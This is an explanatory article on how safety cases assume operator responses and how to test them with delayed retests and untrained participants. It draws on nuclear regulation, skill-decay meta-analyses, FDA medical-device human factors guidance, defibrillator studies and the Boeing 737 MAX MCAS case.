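# Testing Human-Automation Teamwork: Delayed Retests and Untrained Operators in Safety-Critical Systems

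## What is assumed about the operator, and how to test it

Many safety-critical systems run automatically most of the time and depend on a person when the automation fails or reaches its limits. For example, pilots have to fly the plane when the autopilot disconnects, and a nurse has to respond when an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a steady rate, sounds an alarm. An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or takes over from such a system. This includes people who would never call themselves operators, such as a car driver or a passer-by who opens the defibrillator on a station wall.

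Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its maker or owner usually has to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough. Engineers call this argument a safety case. Much of it concerns hardware and software, but it also states or implies what the operator will notice, decide and do, and how fast. This is the operator assumption. If it is wrong, the system can be unsafe even when the rest of the argument is sound.

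Designers have to make assumptions about operators because they cannot automate a response to every failure, least of all a failure of the automation itself. In *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, advises its inspectors that the safety of a nuclear installation often requires claims on human action. ONR calls these "human-based safety claims" and counts an action as substantiated only when evidence shows that people can do it and will do it reliably enough. Under its principles, designers should keep dependence on people to a minimum and make safety systems start automatically when a fault develops quickly. Some claims on human action remain, and they are not always well supported. When ONR assessed the UK EPR, a reactor design from EDF and AREVA, it raised a formal issue because the human-based claims were inadequately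 substantiated.

### From alarm to action

"The crew will open the valves" assumes that the operator will notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out, all within the time available. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) divides the task in nearly the same way (detect, diagnose, plan, act) and places it on a timeline. The alarm reaches the operator at T1. The operator has understood the problem and is ready to act at Tp, and completes the action at Tc. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. The claim holds only if Tc comes before T3.

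ONR then adds a handicap. However quick the operators may be, the safety case should not normally count on any manual action in the first thirty minutes after the alarm. The earliest start it can count on is therefore

T2 = Tp or T1 + 30 minutes, whichever is later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators need 12 minutes to work out what has happened and another 10 to open the valves. In practice, they might finish 22 minutes after the alarm. In the safety case, they finish after 40 minutes, and the plant has to stay safe without their help until then. The 18-minute difference is a margin for errors in the analysis of how people perform.

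The thirty-minute figure is a design rule, and ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic study of how long operators take. It is based on the premise that operators are most likely to make errors just after the onset of an event, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet grasp the situation. ONR accepts less time where the task is simple. A crane driver, for example, already has hands on the controls and only has to stop.

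Operators in aviation and driving often have only seconds to respond, as in the 737 MAX failure for which Boeing made assumptions about pilots' responses. That leaves no time to make up for a slow diagnosis, so assumptions about how operators will respond need better evidence.

A test also needs to record which part of the response goes wrong. A nurse may hear the alarm at once but misread its cause, or a pilot may know the cause but take too long over the checklist. If the test records only success or failure, the designer cannot tell whether to change the alarm, the display or the training. Operators can also be worse at noticing problems when the automation is good. ONR asks analysts to look for places where people may rely so heavily on automatic protection that they no longer do their own part reliably.

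ONR's principles allow a safety case to rely on an operator only if there is enough time, adequate information for diagnosis, a written procedure (on existing plants) and suitable training. Safety cases do not always state when that training took place. Nuclear plants allow for the time since training by repeating it. The reference levels of the Western European nuclear regulators, which ONR treats as good practice, call for operators to practise the procedures for early action regularly in a full-scale simulator. Hospital wards seldom have anything comparable for a new model of pump, and car owners have nothing. In those settings, a "trained operator" may have finished the course this morning or two years ago.

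### Four conditions for a test

The easiest test to arrange is a simulated failure immediately after participants have been trained on the system. A good result shows that the task is feasible and that the course can teach it. People who do poorly on the day of training are unlikely to do better months later, so a bad result is decisive.

*Learning versus performance* (2015), a review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork of experiments on motor and verbal learning, concluded that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to long-term learning. Some changes to a course improve one while worsening the other. Learners themselves mistake progress during practice for lasting learning. A manufacturer that adjusts its training until everyone passes the end-of-course test could therefore, in principle, reduce how much operators retain.

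A delayed retest measures skill decay, the loss of trained skill or knowledge through disuse. Experimenters repeat the end-of-training test after a fixed retention interval, the time since training or last practice, and measure how far performance has dropped. Participants do not practise during the interval. For a safety case, the interval should match how long staff go without practice at work. If they get a refresher once a year, a retest after two weeks gives little evidence of how they would perform in month eleven. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, points out that a retest is itself practice. Someone who takes a retest at one month and another at six has not gone six months without using the skill. Retesting different people at each interval avoids this problem, but few studies do it.

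In the untrained condition, participants get no training on the system under test. This shows how well people can operate the system when guided only by its design, through its labels, alarms and layout. Many real operators are in this position, such as an agency nurse on a first shift or the driver of a hire car. The condition also provides the baseline needed to measure how much training contributes.

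"Untrained" here means untrained on the system, not in the job. A nurse who has given infusions for fifteen years but has never used this pump is untrained on it, though she knows what a plausible dose looks like. A student volunteer is untrained on the pump and also unskilled at the task. A test with students would underrate the nurse in some respects. It might overrate her in others, because she has habits from the old pump and may reach for a button that is no longer there. Anyone reporting an untrained test therefore has to describe what participants knew about both the system and the work.

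First exposure is the first time a participant experiences the event, whether a failure or a request to take over. A person can be thoroughly trained on a system without ever having experienced its failure. First exposure matters most for noticing and diagnosing, because a participant who has seen the failure once will expect it the next time. ONR's premise about error just after onset is consistent with this, and so is its advice that inspectors should treat claims of early action in severe accidents with considerable caution. Operators will have experienced such accidents only in exercises and perhaps in limited simulator sessions.

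Studying first exposure takes many participants because each can supply only one, and averaging ten trials per person discards most of the information about it. First exposure also combines with the other conditions, sometimes by accident. If the delayed retest repeats a failure from the end-of-training test, it measures memory but no longer measures surprise.

### How fast trained skill fades

Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, and several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give average rates. Most report the loss as an effect size, d:

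d = (average score at retest − average score after training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. A d of −1 means the average score has fallen by one standard deviation, which is a large effect by the usual convention (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the classic analysis, drew 189 data points from 53 articles. It reported almost no loss within a day of training (d = −0.01) and a loss of about −1.4 after more than a year without use. Later authors often repeat those two figures, which suggest a steady decline, but the detailed results are less regular. Loss was about −1.5 for intervals of one to two weeks, −0.65 for one to three months and −1.3 for more than a year, and the last figure rests on three data points. Loss tends to grow with time,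 but the 1998 data cannot support a curve.

Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, looked only at research relevant to workplace training, with 111 effects from 35 manuscripts. The average loss was much smaller, at −0.38. For intervals longer than a day, it ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 and had no clear linear relation to the length of the interval.

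The current figures come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin* by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman. It is several times larger than its predecessors, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and it treats time as continuous instead of sorting studies into unequal bins. For each month without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations, while speed and scores that mix speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. Trainees had lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months, in mixed scores after about 11 months, and in speed after about 13 months.

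The half-lives follow from simple arithmetic, which Tatel's dissertation, the forerunner of the review, sets out. For accuracy, training raised performance by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The fitted line begins with a loss of about 0.25 at the very start of the interval and adds 0.08 a month. After six months the loss is 0.25 + 6 × 0.08 = 0.73, or roughly half of 1.49. The same calculation for other intervals gives the share of the training gain that remains:

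| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 15 | 5% | 42% | 39% |

The estimates in the lower rows are less reliable than those in the upper ones. Nearly half of the retention intervals in the main analyses were a week or shorter, so the estimates for a year and beyond depend on a minority of studies and on the trend being linear.

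The true losses may be larger. In 378 of the 1,352 effects that Tatel coded for the dissertation, people scored better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those gains came after more than a week. Because people rarely improve without practice, Tatel suspects that many retests let participants relearn as they went, that some participants traded speed for accuracy, and that some had practised without anyone recording it. But accuracy faded faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world ones, so the average would overstate the loss of working skills. Nobody yet knows which bias is stronger, so a designer would be unwise to treat 6.5 months as a fixed value.

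#### Thinking, sequences and movement

A second reservation, which matters more for operator assumptions, is that Tatel and Ackerman counted only skills that end in a physical action, such as intubating a patient but not reciting the steps. Their figures therefore bear mainly on the "act" part of an operator's response. For diagnosing and choosing, the older analyses are still the better source, and their results are less encouraging. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues found a loss of −1.15 on cognitive tasks against −0.75 on physical ones. Some of the cognitive tasks were as artificial as memorising nonsense syllables, so the size of the gap is doubtful. Wang's results differ in the same direction, with the most decay in tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical content, and the least in tasks that were mostly physical.

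The word "procedural" has two meanings here. In the 2025 review it means know-how with a motor component. In aviation research a procedural task is a fixed sequence of steps, such as an emergency checklist, as opposed to continuous control, such as holding a course. In *The Doing*, a review for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) describes repeated findings that people lose the ability to perform fixed sequences sooner than continuous control. In one simulation of space flight, performance on procedures had declined sharply after a month, while continuous control held up reasonably well for three months.

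The meta-analyses only partly agree. Wang found more decay in fixed sequences, Arthur and colleagues found less, and Tatel found a reliable difference only for mixed scores. Arthur and colleagues plausibly attributed their result to the many cognitive tasks among their continuous ones. For an emergency checklist that a crew may need once in a career, it seems prudent to assume the faster rate of decay until a retest shows otherwise.

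#### Practice beyond mastery

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the standard for proficiency. If a trainee needs ten trials to get one perfect run, five more would be 50% overlearning. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which Tatel discusses, found that overlearning moderately improved retention (d = 0.63). The 1998 analysis could not confirm this, largely because 83% of its data points had no information on overlearning. Gawron cites an earlier review which concluded that a person's level at the end of training is the main predictor of retention, whatever the interval.

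The benefit of extra practice may have a limit. In one tracking experiment that Gawron describes, people with eight hours of practice did no better than people with one hour when retested two years later. Tatel adds that few courses train people until a skill becomes automatic, with exceptions such as soldiers drilled in assembling a rifle. A typical course ends when the trainee first passes, before any extra practice.

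#### The first trial counts

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Early studies showed this, including one by a psychologist who went back to typing after 25 years and again after 50. The earlier review that Gawron cites found that retraining took less than half as many trials as the original training. The usual explanation is that forgetting leaves part of the skill in place. Some of the apparent loss is difficulty retrieving the skill, and the first attempts supply the cues that bring it back.

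This is encouraging for refresher courses, but it can mislead anyone designing a retest. If a participant fails the first trial and succeeds in the next nine, the average is 90%, but an operator facing a real failure gets only the first trial. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the quality of the early chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Tatel tried to use only first trials in the analysis, but many studies had published only averages.

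A retest can also overstate how much skill people have kept if its setting matches the original test. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of −0.94 when the retest used the same location and protocol as the original test, and −2.07 when either had changed, though the larger figure is based on only four data points. Even so, emergencies usually happen outside the training room, and a retest held there leaves out the change of setting, which is one of the most likely causes of failure.

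### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A manufacturer tests a device on three groups of twenty operators, all of whom do the same kind of work. Each operator faces one simulated failure and has to respond correctly in time.

- Right after training, 19 of 20 succeed.
- Six months after training, with no practice in between, 15 of 20 succeed.
- With no training on the device, 11 of 20 succeed.

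Training added 19 − 11 = 8 successes. Six months later 19 − 15 = 4 of them had gone, so half of the gain survived. In general,

share of gain surviving = (delayed − untrained) / (immediate − untrained) = (15 − 11) / (19 − 11) = 1/2.

If the manufacturer published only the first figure, a 95% success rate, readers would expect one failure in twenty. Among operators tested six months after training, one in four fails. Readers would also credit the course with all 19 successes, although on these figures 11 would have happened without it. And they would not learn about the nine untrained operators who failed, whose mistakes are the best available guide to what is confusing about the device.

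How to interpret the 19 successes after training and the 15 six months later depends on how many untrained operators succeeded. If 15 did, the course added four successes, and all four were lost within six months. If only 3 did, the course added 16, and 12 of those, or three quarters, remained. The manufacturer would have quite different reasons to pay for refresher training in each case.

A surviving share of one half is close to the table's 52% for accuracy at six months, but the share here is based on pass rates, not accuracy. A pass rate, as Tatel notes, counts someone who barely passed the same as a near-expert. Several of the 15 may now be barely passing, so the pass rate could drop suddenly in a retest at nine months. With only twenty people in a group, the difference between 19 and 15 could also easily be due to chance.

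The example depends on using three separate groups. If the manufacturer had saved money by retesting the original twenty operators on the same failure, some of the 15 successes would have come from operators who recognised the test.

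## Medical devices: testing after a delay and without training

A nurse responding to a new infusion pump's first alarm may have seen a demonstration three weeks ago, or may have been off duty that day. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises manufacturers to allow for both situations when they test. The FDA decides whether companies can sell such devices in the United States, but this guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

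### Training and delay

The guidance covers the human factors validation test, which a manufacturer runs at the end of development. People who resemble the future users use the final version of the device, usually in a simulated setting, while observers record what goes wrong. If most or all real users will get little or no training, participants should get none. If real users will be trained, the participants' training should be comparable in content, format and delivery. FDA considers a test invalid if participants have had different training from real users.

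Trained participants should wait before the test. In some cases FDA accepts a break of an hour, such as a lunch break. In others it advises one or more days, particularly where the manufacturer needs to find out whether forgetting is itself a risk. The test protocol should state the length of the gap.

When participants make errors on important tasks, a manufacturer that proposes additional training or a rewritten manual must supply data showing that it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Because training and instructions depend on the user's memory, FDA ranks them below changes to the device. For example, a tube that fits only the correct socket prevents a wrong connection even if the nurse has forgotten the training.

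Manufacturers often do not know how much training their users will get. In *Training And Memory Decay In Simulated-Use Testing*, Cherne and Anderson (2018), consultants who run simulated-use tests, suggest finding out through telephone interviews. They note that home dialysis patients complete a course lasting several weeks and receive a certificate, while people who inject themselves at home may get thorough instruction or none. Cherne and Anderson therefore consider untrained participants a conservative choice for testing an injection device, and they also suggest testing a trained and an untrained group side by side. In their experience, FDA may tell a manufacturer to drop training from the test if the manufacturer cannot justify including it.

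### Looking for causes

Participants must perform every critical task. FDA defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it incorrectly or not at all. The manufacturer decides in advance what counts as success. Participants may consult the manual if real users would have it, but nobody may tell them to. They must not think aloud while they work, since real users do not. Observers record close calls, in which a participant makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time.

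An interviewer then asks about each error, and the manufacturer traces it to its root cause. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The interviewer learns that the options on the screen confused them. Two others were also confused but happened to choose correctly, so counting errors alone would have understated the problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again.

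Not every error leads to a redesign. In another of FDA's examples, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but they did not use the wipe at home. FDA would accept the remaining risk because a new design would be unlikely to change the habit and the test's benefits outweigh the risk.

The number of attempts in a test should match real use. Someone learning a device for daily use may reasonably have several tries. For an over-the-counter defibrillator, FDA advises a single session, because a user in an emergency would not get a second attempt. A single session also ensures that the test measures only first-time use.

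### Why fifteen participants

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who use the same pump count as separate groups, so that pump needs at least 30. The purpose is to discover problems. Suppose that a share p of users would make a certain error and that n people take the test independently. The probability that at least one of them makes the error is

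1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an error that 10% of users make, 15 participants give 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. The chance falls quickly for rarer errors:

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it among 15 people | Chance of seeing it among 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 96% | over 99% |

The formula shows why a small group can be useful, but FDA notes that users differ in how likely they are to run into a problem and that nobody knows p beforehand. FDA instead based its figure of 15 on an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying computer experience used a piece of software. Faulkner then checked how many of the known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and 90% at worst, while samples of five found 86% on average and 55% at worst.

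Those percentages offer limited reassurance about medical devices. They cover only problems that at least one of the 60 people encountered, and the software was not a medical device. FDA calls 15 participants a practical minimum and says that some types of device may need more.

Even if all 15 participants succeed, the manufacturer has not shown that 90% of users would, let alone 99.9%. About one in five such tests would miss an error that 10% of users make. The manufacturer would need to calculate a confidence bound to put an upper limit on the error rate, and would need a much larger group to show that the rate is low. The FDA acknowledges that the test is mainly qualitative and is not meant to measure how often errors occur. A hospital therefore cannot use a passed validation test as a measure of how reliably nurses respond to an alarm.

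### An hour or several months

The delay between training and testing affects how likely a test with 15 people is to reveal an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users would make a certain error six months after training, but only 3% would make it after a lunch break. The chance of seeing the error at least once among 15 people would be 79% after six months and 37% after lunch. A manufacturer that tested after lunch would therefore probably miss the problem, even though it had followed the guidance.

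After an hour's delay, participants have to recall the steps themselves instead of repeating the trainer's last sentence. The delay may also be realistic, as in Cherne and Anderson's example of a person with diabetes who learns to use a glucose meter and needs it after the next meal. *A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting* describes a validation test of a system that records when patients take their medicine. Participants had 40 minutes of training, in which they also gave a demonstration themselves, and then spent at least an hour away from the test room without any materials. For a system that patients use regularly, this approximates the first day at home fairly well, but it does not measure how well a patient would use the system after stopping for four months.

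An adrenaline injector may sit in a drawer for years after training, so a test gap of an hour is a poor substitute for the real delay. The usual argument for a short gap is that most forgetting happens early, so an hour would capture most of it. This argument relies on Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. The consultancy Emergo by UL cites a figure of 58% retained after 20 minutes. But Ebbinghaus measured his own memory for meaningless syllables, and trained skills do not seem to follow the same pattern, since Arthur and colleagues found near-zero loss within a day in their analysis. The trend for accuracy in Tatel and Ackerman's review gives the short gap more support, but the loss after an hour is still only about a third of the loss after six months and a fifth of the loss after a year.

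Manufacturers have practical reasons to keep the gap between training and testing short, and FDA's *Training Decay Selection for Medical Products Pilot Human Factors Study* (2019) lists several. Surgeons in a rare specialty may have to travel across the country twice. An operating-room team has to return together. Some participants will not return, and those who do may be unusually conscientious, so a longer gap can make the timing more realistic but the sample less representative. When the consultancy UserWise informally surveyed four makers of injection devices, their gaps ranged from one day to two weeks.

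Clark (2016), in *Training Decay Selection for Usability Validation*, proposed choosing the gap between training and testing by type of task, using general curves that researchers had yet to work out in detail. The 2019 document is the protocol for an FDA-sponsored study meant to supply such curves. The study was to train people on an insulin pump, chosen because it was fairly difficult, and retest separate groups after an hour, a day or a week. Another group would get no training, which the protocol treats as "infinite training decay". The tasks ranged from filling the pump's reservoir by hand to knowing the difference between a background dose and a mealtime dose.

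The design is a weak guide to long gaps because all trained participants got extra practice from a baseline test on the same tasks straight after training, and the longest interval was a week. Even with a clear result, manufacturers would have to guess how users perform after more than a week, including after gaps of a year or more.

Emergo by UL has suggested having participants study other material between training and test, which might make a short break behave like a longer one. The theory is that new information interferes with the memory of earlier information. A manufacturer would still have to show that this interference produces the same errors as months without practice, and for that it would need to test a group that had waited for months.

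When users may go years between training and use, an untrained group is probably the better choice to represent them in a test. If untrained people can operate the device safely, the manufacturer has much less reason to worry about how much trained people forget. The substitution is imperfect because someone who half remembers the training may act with misplaced confidence where a newcomer would read the label.

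### What manufacturers must submit since 2026

For years, FDA has asked for test data in some applications without always making clear which devices needed them. On 29 May 2026 it issued *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, which took effect on 1 August. Its flowchart sorts applications into three categories.

For a modified device, the manufacturer first checks whether the change affects the user interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. If it affects none of these, a conclusion and a short summary are enough (Category 1). If it affects any of them, or if the device is new, the manufacturer looks for critical tasks. A written rationale is enough if a new device has no critical tasks, or if a modification adds none and doesn't affect existing ones (Category 2).

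Under the FDA's draft guidance of December 2022, a manufacturer that found critical tasks had to submit a full report with validation test data (Category 3). The final version adds a step, Decision Point D (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). The manufacturer considers how people have used the interface in the past, how complex it is and whether existing safeguards are adequate. Based on this assessment, it may submit a rationale instead of new test data, even if the device has critical tasks.

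A new single-use blood lancet, for example, has critical tasks but is simple and closely resembles lancets already on the market, so FDA would accept a rationale in place of a new test. FDA would expect a new test if the maker of an implanted infusion pump replaced the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, because that interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

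The change concerns what FDA sees. At a town hall in July 2026, FDA staff confirmed that the categories do not affect how a manufacturer should design its tests. FDA also revised the 2016 guidance on 3 August. Research Collective, a human factors firm, lists changes from the agency's revision history, and these concern definitions, documentation and a deleted report template. The advice on untrained participants and delays still applies.

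If an old test used too short a delay between training and testing, the problem may still go unnoticed for longer. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, quotes the condition that a rationale for a modified device should contain objective evidence that the existing safeguards remain effective. If training is among those safeguards and the original participants waited an hour between training and testing, evidence from that test does not cover users who trained last year. Reviewers may still ask for test results, and Lenz advises companies to have them ready even when they believe they need not submit them.

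### Defibrillators in untrained hands

An automated external defibrillator (AED) gives an electric shock to a person in cardiac arrest. It analyses the heart rhythm through two adhesive pads and speaks instructions. The operator has to switch it on, bare the chest, stick the pads in the right places, keep everyone clear and, on most models, press a button.

In 1999, Gundry and colleagues at the University of Washington ran the best-known test of untrained operators, comparing schoolchildren with paramedics in the use of automated external defibrillators (AEDs). The children took an average of 90 seconds to complete a defibrillation and the paramedics took 67, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*. CBS News reported that all fifteen children felt confident that they could use the device on a family member.

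The 23-second gap between sixth-graders and paramedics suggests that the device is well designed. But the children had about a minute of instruction on how to remove the pads and where to place them, and they took the test right afterward. The experiment therefore tested people immediately after very brief training, rather than without any.

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students without any instruction in a mock cardiac arrest. The students were in their first week at university and had not yet attended a course. They did better when they repeated the exercise after brief, general instruction, but some of that improvement may have come from practice on the first attempt.

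Defibrillator pads often cause trouble. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, a 2020 simulation with 90 laypeople, some participants worked alone and others were guided by a dispatcher over a voice or video call. Those without guidance delivered the shock sooner, after 84 seconds on average, compared with 94 with a voice call and 107 with video. They took longer to switch the device on (33 seconds, compared with 18 with voice and 15 with video) but made up the time when attaching the pads.

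Across the three groups, 28% of participants left the cover on a pad, 24% put a pad in the wrong place, 12% did not connect the cable, and 94% did not make sure that other people were clear before the shock. Participants can therefore have a good average time and still make errors that could prevent the shock from working or injure a helper.

With these error rates, the detection formula gives a test with 15 people an 86% chance of revealing the unconnected cable. About 6% of participants did not begin by switching the device on, and the same test would have only a 58% chance of revealing that error.

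More recent studies have made the task more realistic. A bare mannequin leaves out the step of getting through a shirt and coat. In *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation*, Omatsu, Matsuyama and colleagues (2026) dressed the mannequin and randomly assigned 40 students to work with or without scissors. But they started timing when the student switched on the AED, which excluded the stage at which the unguided participants in the 2020 study lost the most time relative to the others.

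*The impact of drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 simulation study, included the time needed to fetch the device. All twelve volunteers, half of whom had previously learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), delivered a shock, on average 112 seconds after hearing that the drone had arrived. During that time, they left the simulated patient without chest compressions for an average of 110 seconds. The benchmark for such interruptions is ten seconds at most.

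### Defibrillator skills after months

Basic life support courses teach AED use together with CPR, and researchers have retested lay trainees after much longer gaps than device manufacturers use. In *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, only about 11% of trainees passed three months after the course under either of two teaching methods, although on average they performed more than 13 of the 17 skills adequately. The low pass rate therefore reflects a demanding standard as well as forgetting, and separating the two would require the pass rate on the day of training.

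*Supplementary dataset to self-learning training compared with instructor-led training* is a larger data set that compares the same people's individual skills directly after training and six months later. Among 521 people taught by an instructor, 32% had got worse at opening the patient's airway and 12% had improved. Fewer had got worse at asking for an AED (11%), and 9% had improved. The data include only people who came back for the retest, so they may understate the loss if those who had forgotten most stayed away.

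*Learning of Basic Life Support through the Flipped Classroom in Secondary Schoolchildren* reports a similar difference between performing the essential action and completing the full procedure. Few of the schoolchildren could carry out the AED sequence in the right order without a mistake even after training, and fewer still could at six and twelve months. But almost all delivered an effective shock both after training and at six months. A device that talks users through the steps may well help them deliver the shock when their memory of the sequence has faded. By twelve months, a smaller proportion delivered an effective shock, a decline that a retest at six months or earlier would have missed.

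## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumed pilot responses and the tests behind them

Airline pilots practise for failures far more often than most nurses or drivers do, so an aircraft manufacturer can reasonably expect more of them when something fails. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967, it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a particular malfunction straight away. That malfunction occurred on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

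The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in both foreign inquiries because the aircraft were built in the United States. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares Boeing's assumptions with preliminary flight recorder data.

### How one sensor triggered MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the model before it. They tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots move the same surface to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its course without constant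 pressure on the control column.

MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, was enough to meet the last condition. Pilots could stop or reverse the trim movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after they stopped trimming. To stop it permanently, they had to disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches, and then they had to trim by hand.

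On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59° higher. Around take-off, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Messages then appeared because the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The crews had all of these warnings before MCAS first activated, and MCAS kept activating because the false reading persisted.

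### Four assumptions and a hazard class

Before certification, a manufacturer lists what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft and classes each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, the crew's procedures and the training. Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions about pilots when it assessed MCAS, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft:

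- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counteract it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- If the controls become heavier, the pilot acts immediately to relieve the force, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- The crew follows the procedures it has learned by heart for dealing with the failure.

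Boeing's assumptions for flight controls were the same on all its models and were consistent with FAA regulations. For example, an FAA flight-test guide treated heavy control forces after a failure as brief because the pilot would trim them away immediately.

The first assumption covers noticing and diagnosing the problem, which are usually the difficult parts of a response. The fourth depends on memory. None of them gives a time in seconds.

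Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise unintended trim from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. If the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure: hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the cutout switches and trim by hand. On this reasoning, the malfunction would at worst reduce the crew's control or increase its workload, so Boeing classed it as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

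Boeing's reasoning was about continuous trim, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots corrected it. Intermittent movement that responds to the trim switches may look much less like a runaway stabilizer.

Because Boeing counted on pilots to respond as assumed, it classified the hazard as less severe, and the systems supporting MCAS had to meet only the requirements for that classification. If Boeing had been less sure of the pilots, it might have had to make the malfunction rarer or the alerts clearer.

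FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a correct pilot response if the crew could overcome the failure in the time available without exceptional skill. But Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) found no working definition of "exceptional pilot skill" in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, their literature review from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. Manufacturers define the term themselves, and evaluators judge it subjectively.

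### The simulator test

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering flight simulator. The engineers fed in a trim command that moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate a faulty sensor. In one scenario, the stabilizer moved as far as MCAS could move it. The trim wheel turned, the control column took more force to hold, and the instruments showed the nose going down. Boeing used the pilots' assessments to support the hazard classification.

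In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots reevaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the hazard class unchanged.

Because the sensor in the simulator was working normally, the stick shaker did not activate and no messages about airspeed or altitude appeared. The stabilizer trim safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include these effects either. Boeing explained that it was evaluating how pilots responded to unintended MCAS movement, whatever the cause.

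That is a sensible way to find out whether a pilot can physically control the aircraft, since many faults might move the stabilizer and repeating the test for each would take a long time. But the cause determines what else happens in the cockpit, and a pilot whose only problem is a moving trim wheel has very little to diagnose. Pilots who come to a simulator to assess a hazard also expect something to go wrong, so even their first attempt is a weak test of how they would respond when surprised.

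The test could therefore show that pilots were able to counter the trim when nothing else was wrong, but the safety assessment needed a broader claim. On the accident flights, the crews first had to work out which of several alerts mattered most.

### Three flights with the same fault

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft on the flight before the accident, with the same 20° disagreement between the sensors. The stick shaker ran for the entire flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout, moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once and set them to cutout again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude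 and a runaway stabilizer, and flew on to their destination with manual trim.

On the next flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. The crew trimmed against MCAS and extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from acting for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed and moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed.

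These pilots re-trimmed, as Boeing's third assumption required, and did so repeatedly. But trimming only interrupted MCAS, so the crew could keep responding correctly to each movement without dealing with the cause.

On 7 November 2018, before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading to the flight manual. The FAA instructed crews to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

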